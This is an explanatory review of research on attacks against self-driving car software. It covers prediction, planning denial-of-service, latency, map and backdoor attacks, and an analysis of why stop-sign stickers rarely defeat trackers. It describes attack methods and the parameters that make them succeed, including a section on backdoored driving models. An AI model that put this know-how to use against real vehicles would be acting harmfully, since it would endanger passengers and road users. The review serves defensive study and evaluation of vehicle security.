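Zhang and colleagues derived 12 attack vectors from paths that no published attack had used. Several target two sensors at once, such as the camera and lidar, or satellite positioning and motion sensors. Others use false objects to exploit an overcautious planner, or chain different attacks to hold a car at a junction.

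They checked three of the 12 on recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives:

| Error introduced | Effect in the software |
|---|---|
| A nearby car receives the label "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker drops the car's history, and the system stops predicting its path |
| Lidar data arrives one second late | The fused detector misses a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The car's own position is wrong by less than a metre | The system predicts that another vehicle will accelerate towards the car |

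These are proofs of concept. The researchers put each error directly into the software rather than causing it with a physical attack, and the software included no planner. The car in a recording also follows the same route whatever the software outputs. The checks support the middle step of each path, in which one module's error causes another's, but they do not test whether an attacker could cause the first error or whether the car would crash as a result. By the definition in the 2022 SoK, the checks are not system-level evaluations.

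Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 specialists in vehicle security to each review the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On every measure of correctness, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct. They rated the graphs' treatment of uncertainty lowest, with 53% approval. Most thought an expert could draw such a graph in under an hour.

This is encouraging for a pilot study, but it tests only whether the graphs match the specialists' understanding of the attacks. If a paper's authors are wrong about what their attack would do to a car, they may well approve a graph that repeats the mistake. The study covered 13 categories of attack. The text gives the total as 38, but the table of attacks lists only 34.

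### What other surveys put first

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) also rank sensor fusion as the main problem in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*. They reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception, published from 2019 to 2025, and found seven that dealt with fusion. In some of those seven, the attack still interfered with only one sensor. Khan and colleagues cite four studies of coordinated attacks on several sensors.

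They blame this partly on the difficulty of attacking several sensors at once, which requires precise timing, expensive equipment and knowledge of both lasers and machine learning. Few groups have all of these. They also think researchers trust sensor fusion too readily. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding others as a defence without testing whether the combination would stop the attack.

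The next gap they identify is the lack of research on slow damage, such as a gradual change to a lidar's calibration that cannot be seen in any single frame. The gap after that is a shortage of real-world tests, as they found such tests in only 15 papers.

Real-world tests differ from system-level tests. Eykholt and colleagues ran a real-world test of a detector alone by filming altered stop signs outdoors. The test by Shen and colleagues was system-level because it ran a complete driving system, but it took place in simulation, with no physical sign. The 15 papers in the later survey therefore do not show whether the 25.4% in the earlier one has risen.

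*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers about testing self-driving systems and identified seven demands. The first listed is a wider range of *corner cases*, meaning rare and difficult driving situations. A closer match between simulation and the road is second, more comprehensive testing criteria are third, and effective defences against attacks are fourth.

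The order of that list is not a formal ranking, and the sample is limited. Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails, kept 90 complete responses and added ten from a pilot among their own contacts. More than half of the participants worked at research institutes. Still, the answers show that someone who has to approve a driving system has many possible problems to consider besides an attacker with a sticker. Two of the demands that come before defences in the list concern the quality of testing in general.

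Gupta and Passerone do not rank gaps by counting papers. Their main proposal for future work is a standard benchmark for vehicle vision, with agreed datasets, measures and test procedures. This would make it easier to compare one attack or defence with another. But a benchmark that tests only the vision system would leave the AI-to-system gap open, even if researchers adopted it widely.

These priorities overlap, because fusion is part of the system around the targeted model. An attack that nobody has tried against fusion has not been fully tested at system level. Zhang's and Khan's groups in effect single out the part of the missing evaluation that they consider most likely to change the result. Their emphasis on fusion suits a car with cameras, lidar and radar, but it matters less for a car with only cameras, where the tracker and the planner are the main things left to test.

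### Three attacks from 2026

Three recent attacks show how differently researchers still test their work. They are examples only, and far too few to yield a new percentage.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the images from two lenses. Repeated patterns such as stripes can cause errors in this comparison. In one driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system measured part of that vehicle as closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The team used both simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and developed defences.

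That goes further than testing a detector on photographs. The university's account does not make clear whether the test car braked by itself or the researchers inferred the braking from the distance error. The work would count as system-level evaluation with a real vehicle only if the car braked by itself. It also matters for safety, since an ordinary fence can produce the same kind of pattern without an attacker.

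A group from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack at VehicleSec 2026, a conference on vehicle security. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attack works on both lidar and cameras and requires the attacker to put tape over the sensor. This is harder than altering a roadside sign because the attacker has to touch the vehicle, though parked cars are often unattended. Laskov's short notice includes no test results, so it doesn't show whether the work is component-level or system-level.

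Khan and colleagues included in their survey an attack of their own that makes a false pedestrian appear to the camera and the lidar in the same place. They inserted the image and the laser points digitally into recorded street scenes, and they state that this does not establish whether the attack is feasible on the road. The experiment tests only whether a fused detector would accept the false pedestrian, so it is a component-level test even though it covers two sensors.

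### What a count of papers can show

Paper counts show where researchers have worked, which may not be where the danger is greatest. Perception has most of the papers partly because anyone can reach a car's cameras from the roadside and good detectors are free to download. The 2022 SoK found no papers on planning, but that doesn't mean planners are safe. The gap is still useful to know about, especially because the SoK's search was so thorough.

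The 25.4% probably overstates how often researchers test a complete vehicle. The SoK leaves out most purely digital attacks, and studies of those are especially unlikely to include a driving test. It also counts studies with "some forms of" system-level evaluation, including tests in which the driving system controlled only the steering.

The share of defences may be too low because Shen and colleagues left out general methods for making neural networks more robust, which they consider mostly ineffective against attacks on cars. Surveys of published papers also miss any protections that manufacturers keep secret.

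There is also no correct ratio of defences to attacks. A stored map that already contains the stop sign might defeat a dozen different stickers, and ten defences that fail against an attacker who knows about them would be less useful than one that works. Only three of the eight defence papers reported any test against such an attacker. That number is more useful than the 14.3% to someone deciding what to install in a car.

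A count also gives every paper the same weight. A careful study with a moving car can provide more evidence than twenty tests on a detector, but it still counts as one paper. When the numbers are small, one paper can noticeably change a percentage. Camera object detection had two system-level entries out of 27, and its share would have been 11.1% instead of 7.4% if three of the 27 had been system-level.

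The 25.4% is also out of date, because it covers work published up to 2021 and neither later SoK repeats the count. Zhang and colleagues counted tests with sensor fusion (4 in 59), and Khan and colleagues counted tests in the real world (15 in 48). These figures can't be used to tell whether system-level evaluation has become more common since 2021.

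## Areas with little research and what has been added since 2022

Researchers have published attacks in several of the areas where Shen and colleagues found little or no research in 2022. The strongest new evidence is for attacks that target planning or delay processing, which have made complete driving systems stop needlessly or crash in simulation. Most detailed studies of prediction and maps run the software on recorded drives, in which the car cannot react to its own mistakes. Research on map updates, remote assistance and authentication still consists mostly of descriptions of what an attacker might do.

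### Prediction

The planner brakes or changes lane based on the prediction module's forecast of where other road users will go, so a false forecast can directly change how the car drives. Shen and colleagues think researchers neglected this module because it is hard for attackers to reach. An attacker can put a sticker in front of a camera, but the prediction module receives only a processed record of each road user's type, position, speed and heading. To change that record, an attacker has to fool the perception system or drive a real vehicle in a misleading way.

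An attacker who drives a real vehicle can cause a false prediction even when perception works perfectly. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) studies an attacker who drives near the victim along a path calculated to do this. Limits on speed and acceleration restrict the path to movements that a real car could make. Other drivers might see only a car drifting slightly within its lane, while the predictor mistakes the drift for the start of a lane change. The study recommends that predictors also use the map and the rules of the road.

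Many predictors use a map in image form. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) examined whether changing that image or the record of past movements could disturb the prediction and then the planner. An attacker would probably need access to the car's data to change the image, which is harder than driving near the car.

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that few people could drive a calculated path exactly, and that such paths are usually calculated for a victim driving at a certain speed. They instead placed objects around a parked car, which caused the victim's lidar detector to misjudge the car's position and heading. Because of these errors, the victim's tracker and predictor produced a path for the parked car that led into the road.

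The first test of the attack used scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. In the best result, 63% of the false paths crossed the victim's planned path. The paper calls this a "collision rate", although no vehicles collided. The planner's reaction is better evidence of danger. Of 400 planned paths (100 scenes at four speeds), the attack changed more than half to include sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

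The group also drove a test car past a parked Tesla with two sheets of cardboard beside it. At 5 and 10 km/h, the attack shifted the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials. Cardboard in random positions did so in none of ten trials. The researchers recorded the lidar data and ran the driving software on it afterwards, so the car never carried out the planned braking. When they moved the sheets by 30 centimetres, the attack worked in only one of five trials. The attack also depends on the software predicting movement for a parked car, and Zhang and colleagues say Apollo may not do this.

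Lou and colleagues propose a check on whether each change of heading is physically possible. A car at speed v, with distance L between its axles and a maximum steering angle θ, can turn in the time Δt between two frames by at most

Δh = v · Δt · tan θ / L

If a detected car turns faster than this in at least two frames, the software replaces the suspicious readings with estimates based on earlier ones. A parked car should not turn at all. But the software has to estimate the other car's speed from its own perception, which the attack has already disturbed.

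A more recent attack, described in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a fixed camouflage pattern to make a vehicle appear to cut in. The pattern exploits changes in the victim's viewing angle, whereas most adversarial camouflage is designed to work equally well from every angle. As the victim approaches, its detector places the camouflaged vehicle a little further to one side in each frame. The tracker records this as movement, the predictor extends it into the victim's path, and the planner brakes.

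The group evaluated the pattern on 220 nuScenes scenarios with three detectors and two chains of tracker, predictor and planner. In the best result, it triggered hard braking in 87.5% of cases. For the two main categories, SUVs and sedans ahead on the right and travelling in the same direction as the victim, the researchers tested each pattern on scenes they had not used to design it. They had few scenes for other combinations of vehicle type, position and direction, so they designed and tested each of those patterns on the same scene, which is an easier test.

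They added the camouflage to the recorded images by computer rather than painting a real vehicle. Neither Ju's group nor Lou's let the false prediction control a moving car. In such a test, the car would slow down and see the other vehicle from new distances and angles, which might correct the error before the car stopped.

### Planning

A planner can make a bad decision even when perception and prediction are correct. In *semantic denial of service*, an attacker uses ordinary objects or road users to make an overcautious planner stop or give up a necessary manoeuvre, although the car detects them correctly and they do not block its way.

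*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in Autoware, an open-source driving system whose planner required the car to stay at least 1.2 metres from any obstacle. With obstacles on both sides, a car 2 metres wide would need a gap of 4.4 metres, but lanes are commonly between 2.7 and 3.6 metres wide. Two cardboard boxes completely outside the lane could therefore cause the planner to treat an empty lane as blocked.

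Earlier tests of planners looked for aggressive driving that could cause accidents. Overcautious driving can also do harm, by stranding passengers, blocking a fire station or causing a rear-end collision when the car stops suddenly on a fast road. Developers have a strong reason to prefer caution, because a single fatal crash can end a company's driving programme.

Researchers also have difficulty telling whether a bad decision comes from the planner or from an error in the data it receives. Wan and colleagues dealt with this by giving the planner the exact type, size and position of each object. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a *fuzzer*, which runs a program on many varied inputs to find failures. Ordinary fuzzers look for software crashes, so they would miss a planner that stops the car needlessly but keeps running.

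PlanFuzz therefore needs a rule for when stopping is wrong, which Wan and colleagues call a *planning invariant*. For example, a car should keep driving if every stationary obstacle is outside its lane. The tool adds objects to a scene in ways that satisfy the rule, then measures how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, changes them slightly and tries again.

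PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, starting from 40 simulated drives. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. The tool took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw from suitable starting scenes, while an ordinary fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours. Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms.

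They then tried three of the flaws on complete driving systems in simulation:

- Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes outside its lane. It had not moved after 30 minutes, and the code confirmed that it never would.
- Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because its software treated two parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first.
- Apollo gave up a lane change because a vehicle was following closely, although the lane it needed was empty.

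These are system-level results, since the car's actions determined what its sensors recorded next. A test with a real vehicle provided weaker evidence because Autoware's software did not control the car. For safety, a person drove the car past a box and a bin while it recorded lidar data. The software produced a decision to stop in every frame of the recording.

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from overcautious safety margins or assumptions about what other road users intend. Engineers could reduce the margins, but the car might then pass too close to a pedestrian. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed but leave the design of such a rule to future work.

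Their tests covered open-source planners with handwritten rules. In 2022 they considered learned planners experimental, but cars on public roads now use them. A learned planner has no 1.2-metre constant for an engineer to correct, though it may have picked up similar caution in training. An attacker can target the route itself in an end-to-end system, as Sun, Li and colleagues did in simulation in *Beyond Crash* (2026).

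### Availability

A correct answer can be useless if it arrives late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A car that brakes gently at once stops in 32 metres. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the car travels about 35 metres before it begins to brake, which leaves only about 5 metres. Even if it then brakes twice as hard, it reaches the pedestrian at about 41 km/h.

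Delays had attracted little attention in driving research, partly because a detector's neural network takes about the same time to process every image of a given size. An attacker has more influence over how long the later steps take. The software compares overlapping boxes in pairs to remove duplicate detections, so the work grows with the square of the number of boxes. Early latency attacks exploited this by filling the image with false detections, but most systems limit how many detections they pass on.

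Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, found a greater weakness in the tracker. Because it remembers lost objects, false ones from earlier images can accumulate even when each new image contains only a limited number. If D is the maximum number of detections per image and R is the number of frames for which the tracker remembers a lost object, it may hold up to R × D objects. It then has to compare each of them with up to D new detections, so the work grows as

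R × D²

For example, with a limit of 100 detections and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could have to make 300,000 comparisons per image instead of 10,000.

SlowTrack caused on average 2.9 times as much delay as earlier attacks. In simulated drives with Apollo, its crash rate was about 95% according to the paper's abstract but 70% according to the introduction, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks in both. The attack changed digital images directly, including areas such as the sky that nobody at the roadside could alter.

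The group then tried to cause delays with patterns projected onto real surfaces. In *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), these delays averaged 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenes and types of computer. SlowTrack, which had caused crashes when it could alter whole images, caused only about a ninth as much delay when it was also limited to surfaces that an attacker could reach.

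Ma and colleagues also tested the projected attack with complete driving systems in two simulators. It caused a collision or another violation, such as running a stop sign, in 97% of cases on average, while the earlier attacks it was compared with had no effect. The study measured delays in physical experiments but produced crashes only in simulation, so it does not show a projected pattern causing a real car to crash. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector, and a projected pattern would probably be much fainter in bright daylight.

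As a defence, a car could slow down when it detects that its data is old. This might prevent a crash but cause a needless stop, which would still help an attacker who wants to disrupt a taxi service. End-to-end models may not keep a separate list of tracked objects, so researchers would have to look in them for other sources of delay.

Chen, senior author on the 2022 survey, also co-wrote PlanFuzz and both latency studies. His group and its collaborators have done much to fill the gaps they identified, but independent tests would make the results more convincing.

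### Maps and remote assistance

A stored map can protect a car by recording a stop sign that the camera misses, but this makes the map worth attacking. A false map could affect localisation, prediction and planning at once. Maps need frequent updates because roads change. Shen and colleagues describe how a Waymo vehicle that detects roadworks can update the map and share the change with the rest of the fleet. An attacker who could insert a false change might mislead every car that received it.

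Researchers had concentrated on attacks against the car's own sensors, because self-driving systems are meant to rely mainly on these. A company's update system is also difficult for outsiders to study. Tests have advanced further on *online map construction*, in which a model maps the surroundings from camera images while the car drives. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies such as Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted this technique.

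The group found that such models tend to draw symmetrical roads. They compared two models on 100 nuScenes scenes in which the two edges of the road differ, as at a fork. With no attack, MapTR drew a symmetrical road in 31 scenes according to the paper's table, or 35 according to its text, and VectorMapNet drew one in 60.

The researchers exploited this tendency by placing a bright torch or a printed board at the roadside. In some tests they tried to make a turning disappear from the map, and in others they tried to shift the edge of the road so that the car would turn too early. They gave the resulting maps to a planner and compared the outcomes with those from an undisturbed map and from a simpler random search, which tried several roadside positions and kept the most effective one.

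| Effect on planning | No attack | Light, random search | Light, group's method | Board, random search | Board, group's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path to at least one goal | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A planned path crosses the real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

The model's ordinary mistakes account for much of the problem, since 27% of scenes had an unreachable goal even without an attack, compared with 44% under attack.

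In a test on real roads, the group photographed eight scenes from a vehicle with six cameras. The light removed the turning from the map in all eight, and the board did so in seven. The early-turn attack worked in three scenes with the light and two with the board. The researchers ran the map model on the images but did not let its output control the vehicle. The planning results therefore come from recorded scenes, and the physical results show only that the map was wrong.

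Adding lidar reduced the attack's effect on one model but did not remove it. Lou's group also found that training the model on more asymmetrical roads made it more accurate and weakened the attack. They warn that a false map could spread further if a company combines maps from many cars, but they did not test this. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, still describes weaknesses in map perception as largely unexplored.

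Attackers could also target remote assistance, which lets a driverless car that cannot continue ask a person in an operations centre for help. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker who took over the remote connection could endanger people directly. The risk depends on what remote staff are allowed to do. If they can only suggest a path, the car can still check it against its sensors, but a false command could do much more harm if they can steer or release the brakes.

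Remote staff can also make mistakes without an attack. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones left a Waymo vehicle stuck for more than ten minutes. The car asked for remote help twice, but the help made the situation worse and a roadside team had to come. An attacker who stranded many cars at once might overwhelm both the remote staff and the roadside teams without breaking into any network.

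*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) examines Autoware's source code and shows where outside commands could enter. It identifies 482 possible paths from inputs to outputs that affect safety. Many pass through modules that select driving commands or decide whether to send them to the vehicle. The method was approximate, so engineers would still need to examine these paths, which do not prove that an attacker could control the car. None of the studies described here attacked a working map-update or remote-assistance system.

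### Software and training data

A model with a *backdoor* performs normally until it encounters a trigger chosen by the attacker. Let f be the model and x an ordinary image. The model gives the right output for f(x), but when the trigger is present it gives the attacker's chosen output t:

f(x with trigger) = t

Ordinary test drives are unlikely to reveal the problem because they won't include the trigger. If a company installs the same model in its whole fleet, every car could react to the trigger.

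Shen and colleagues found only one backdoor attack, in which a pattern on a roadside billboard changed an end-to-end model's behaviour in simulation. Lou and colleagues describe others that target lane detection, where an ordinary object such as a traffic cone can be the trigger. An outsider usually has no access to a manufacturer's training data, which helps explain why most researchers prefer to attack a finished model. It remains unclear how many altered examples an attacker would need in a large commercial dataset, and whether the company's data checks would catch them.

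Attackers can also look for flaws in the ordinary code that connects the models. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) describes 18 types of weakness in driving software. One involves the special value "not a number", which can result from an invalid calculation. If the code checks whether a steering command is above the maximum or below the minimum, both comparisons are false for "not a number", so the value passes and may reach the steering.

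To send such a value, an attacker would need access to the internal network that carries messages between the software modules. Autoware uses ROS 2, a common system for robot software, which by default accepts messages from any program on that network, though optional security settings can prevent this.

Haque's group used language models to look for weaknesses in Autoware, whose code is public. The findings need to be sorted by strength of evidence. A *candidate* is a place in the code that looks suspicious, while a *confirmed* weakness is one that someone has triggered by running the real code.

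In *LLMSec-AV*, the models examined 161 functions, including 41 that the researchers added because they contained known problems. The best set-up flagged code near 76% of the 46 known weakness locations. Three conventional analysis tools found none of the 46, and a fourth found one while producing 1,301 alerts.

The result is less impressive than it first appears, because a model received credit for any alert within ten lines of a known location and the best set-up produced 351 alerts. Placing the same number of alerts at random in the functions it had flagged would still have matched 38% of the locations. The researchers also inferred the "known" weaknesses from later corrections to the code, but a correction does not prove that an attacker could have exploited the weakness.

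Researchers tried to confirm 187 suspected faults by generating a small test program for each, but confirmed none. Of these programs, 173 did not compile and one compiled too late to run, so it is still unknown whether the code in those 174 cases is safe. The other 13 ran for 15 minutes each without finding a fault.

The group's other 2026 study, of 740 candidate sites, had a similar outcome and confirmed no weaknesses. Language models wrote 2,960 test programs, of which 652 reached the testing stage. All 37 crashes occurred in substitute code that a model had written to make its program compile, rather than in Autoware. The study also found 2,274 checks on data in Autoware, but only 22 tested whether data was too old and six whether a number was valid. Those counts suggest where engineers should look for problems with delayed data or "not a number" values.

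Both studies used small open-weight models that ran on a single desktop graphics card. Much stronger models are now available, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can find in driving software today. They still show that a successful compilation or a crash means little until someone checks which code ran. PlanFuzz provides firmer evidence of flaws because it ran the planners themselves and triggered each unwanted decision.

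### Privacy and authenticity

Self-driving cars record where their passengers go and film the people they pass. One of the two attacks on private information in the 2022 survey obtained a vehicle's identification number through a compromised software module, and the other targeted the vehicle's location. Shen and colleagues suggest also considering what an attacker could learn from camera images, as researchers have done with drones used to spy on people.

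The surveys found no research on authenticity, meaning how to establish that a person or vehicle is genuine. A taxi has to recognise the passenger who booked it, and the passenger has to know which taxi to enter. Delivery vehicles and their customers have the same problem, and a company may also need to verify a safety driver's identity. If these checks fail, someone could steal a parcel or lead a passenger into the wrong vehicle, even if the car drives perfectly.

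Theft of location data and use of false identities may have been neglected because research on semantic AI security concentrates on errors that change how a vehicle drives, and these attacks may leave its driving unchanged. The newer studies described here do not fill either gap.

The table lists the areas roughly in order of how much evidence there is that an attack would affect a vehicle or its passengers.

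| Area | Evidence | Highest level of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nine confirmed flaws in open-source planners | System-level in simulation, for three flaws |
| Availability | Two attacks on detection and tracking together | System-level in simulation, with delays also measured in physical tests |
| Prediction | Attacks using driven paths, altered maps, roadside objects and camouflage | Driving software run on recordings from a real car |
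| Online map construction | One detailed study of two kinds of attack | Planner run on recorded scenes, and map model run on new images from a real car |
| Backdoors | A few attacks on lane detection and end-to-end driving | System-level in simulation, for an end-to-end model |
| Privacy | Two attacks published by 2021 | System-level in simulation, for location data |
| Software weaknesses found by language models | Two studies with many candidates and none confirmed | Tests of individual functions, most of which failed to run the real code |
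| Remote assistance | Possible routes of attack, including paths in Autoware's code | No attack tested |
| Map updates | Possible routes of attack | No attack tested |
| Authenticity | Possible routes of attack | No attack tested |

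## How a missed stop sign becomes, or fails to become, a missed stop

A sticker makes a car miss a stop only if the planner has no record of the sign when braking should begin. For that to happen, the detector must miss the sign for long enough and at the right distance. In simulated drives published in 2022 and 2023, most existing stop-sign attacks did not make the car miss the stop, even when they fooled the detector in most frames. The result depended on how long the tracker kept a sign in memory, how hard the car braked and how fast it was going.

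### How long a tracker remembers a sign

A tracker starts a *track*, its record of one object, after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames. It deletes the track after the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. While the track exists, the tracker estimates where the object should appear in each new image and looks for a detection near that position. A single match resets the count of misses to zero.

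H filters out brief false alarms, and R bridges gaps in detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to set H to a fifth of a second and R to two seconds. At 20 frames a second, that gives H = 4 and R = 40.

To stop at the line, the car must register the sign before it is closer to the line than its braking distance, which is v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), this distance is about 15 metres under firm braking at 6.0 m/s² and about 26.5 metres under gentle braking at 3.4 m/s².

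While the tracker counts 40 misses, the car travels for two seconds and covers about 27 metres. If the tracker already has a track, the attacker therefore has to keep the sign unseen over 27 metres of road, all of it before the braking point. For the gently braking car, that stretch runs from about 53 metres before the line to 26.5 metres. The same calculation gives very different stretches at lower speeds:

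| Speed | Distance covered in 40 frames | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Where the sign must stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9 m | 3 m | from 12 m to 3 m |
| 15 mph | 13 m | 7 m | from 20 m to 7 m |
| 20 mph | 18 m | 12 m | from 30 m to 12 m |
| 25 mph | 22 m | 18 m | from 41 m to 18 m |
| 30 mph | 27 m | 26.5 m | from 53 m to 26.5 m |

Some detectors cannot recognise even an ordinary stop sign until the car is 20 or 30 metres away. The tracker then has no existing track of the sign, so the attacker only has to prevent four detections in a row before the braking point.

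Driving software often has a shorter memory than recommended. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware. At 20 frames a second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers only 4 metres. Some commercial cars instead use spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

### Why a high success rate may not be enough

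Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and suppose that each frame is independent of the others, like separate throws of a die. The chance that the detector misses the sign in R given frames in a row is then

0.9^R

This is about 1.5% for R = 40 and about 53% for R = 6, so the same sticker and detector could be nearly harmless with one tracker and dangerous with another.

Jia and colleagues made a similar point with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, for which the recommended R is 60. If an attack fools the detector in 59 of every 60 frames, or 98.3%, the one remaining detection can keep the tracker from dropping the object. They concluded that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, and that no existing attack came close to that rate.

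The 98% comes from this division, not from an experiment, and it assumes the attack's failures are spread out in the way that helps the tracker most. If frames were independent, an attack that worked on 98.3% of them would cause 60 misses in a row in about 36% of 60-frame stretches. An attack with a much lower average could also delete the track if its successes fell in consecutive frames.

Real frames are not independent, because the sticker stays the same and a car at 30 mph moves only 67 centimetres between frames. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. An attack's success rate also changes with distance. In recordings by Wang and colleagues, one attack on the detector YOLO v5 hid the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres but in only 0.3% at 15 to 20 metres. If the misses cluster before the braking point, a long run of them is much more likely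 than 0.9^R suggests, but if they cluster elsewhere, even an attack with a very high average success rate may have no effect. The calculation shows how much R matters, but it cannot predict whether a particular car will stop.

Jia and colleagues also found that a tracker can prolong a brief error. In their own attack, the detector places a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treats the shift as movement and keeps predicting it after the detector has recovered. A parked car may seem to pull out for up to two seconds, or a car in front may seem to leave the lane.

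The researchers tested this on 20 video clips recorded from cars. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing track. The attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames on average, and succeeded nearly every time when it fooled three. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for R frames. The researchers altered the clips digitally and did not include a planner or brakes, so the experiment shows that trackers can be fooled but not that a car would crash.

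### The PASS case study

Shen and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks on a moving simulated car in the 2022 survey. Their platform, PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), connects driving software to LG's SVL simulator. The software drives the simulated car using simulated camera images.

The case study covered three attacks that hide a stop sign: ShapeShifter, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and *Seeing isn't Believing*. The car approached a junction on a straight city road at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations in total. It braked at 3.4 m/s², and its tracker used H = 4 and R = 40.

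The researchers ran three versions of the software. One took the distance to the junction from a stored map, and another estimated it from the sign's apparent size. The third combined the camera's detections with a map that already contained the sign.

ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, yet the car ran the stop line only at 10 mph. At that speed, with two of the software versions, it did so in every run and never stopped. When the map included the sign, the car stopped every time. The other two attacks caused no violations at any speed.

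The distances in the first table help to explain ShapeShifter's result. At 10 mph, the attack has to keep the sign hidden between about 12 and 3 metres, which is almost exactly the range where it worked best. At 15 mph, it has to start hiding the sign at 20 metres. ShapeShifter hid the sign in only about 82% of frames within 20 metres at that speed, and the few remaining detections were enough for the tracker to keep tracking the sign. Shen and colleagues give the same general reason, that the tracker still retained the sign from earlier detections.

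A car can still stop after missing a stop sign for many frames in a row if it detects the sign again in time. At 10 mph, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign for 50 consecutive frames, ten more than the tracker needed to delete the track, but the car still stopped. The detector probably found the sign again afterwards. Four detections in a row take a fifth of a second and create a new track, and at 10 mph the car can start braking as late as 3 metres before the line.

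PASS's planner also speeds up again if the tracker loses the sign while the car is slowing down, which the braking-distance formula doesn't account for. An attack that begins to work only after braking has started could therefore still make this car run the stop sign, although a planner that kept to its decision to stop would not.

The case study gives detailed results for only nine of its 45 combinations of speed, light and weather: all five speeds at noon in sunny weather, and two other kinds of light and two other kinds of weather at 25 mph only. No attack caused a violation at 25 mph in any conditions, so these results do not show whether rain or a low sun would change the outcome at 10 mph, where ShapeShifter worked.

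*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar outcome from a contest held on an early version of the platform. Teams designed a pattern for the side of a truck so that a simulated car would fail to detect it and crash. One pattern fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but could not defeat the tracker, and the car avoided the truck. Only a few entries hid the truck long enough to cause a collision.

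### Attacks designed around the vehicle

Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with more detectors and full-size printed signs. They filmed each sign from the roadway, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and divided the approach into nine ranges. For each range, they used at least 400 frames to measure how often the detector missed the sign. They then ran the car in the SVL simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the rate measured for each range.

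They tried five pairings of an attack with a detector, ten times each, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks' average success rate against the detector ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. None made the car run the stop line.

The 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine ranges for YOLO v2, an older detector that never found an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The study counts every miss at those distances as a success for the attack, so an ordinary sign with no sticker would score about 66%. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

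At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack on YOLO v3 had an average success rate of 53%, but the detector found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car reached its braking point.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit the vehicle. Earlier designers had given equal weight to every apparent size of the sign within a broad range. Much of this effort went into distances at which the car had already begun to brake or the sign was still too far away to detect. The redesigned attacks concentrated on the distances in between and accounted for how the sign grows in the image as the car approaches. Each change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and the two together raised it by about 70.

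The table shows how often the car ran the stop line with the redesigned attacks. The original attacks scored 0% in every case listed.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark cases that the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even for an ordinary sign. This conflicts with their first set of results, which lists no violations for ordinary signs with any detector at any of the three speeds. The omitted cases also show that a car whose detector recognises signs only at close range can run a stop sign without being attacked.

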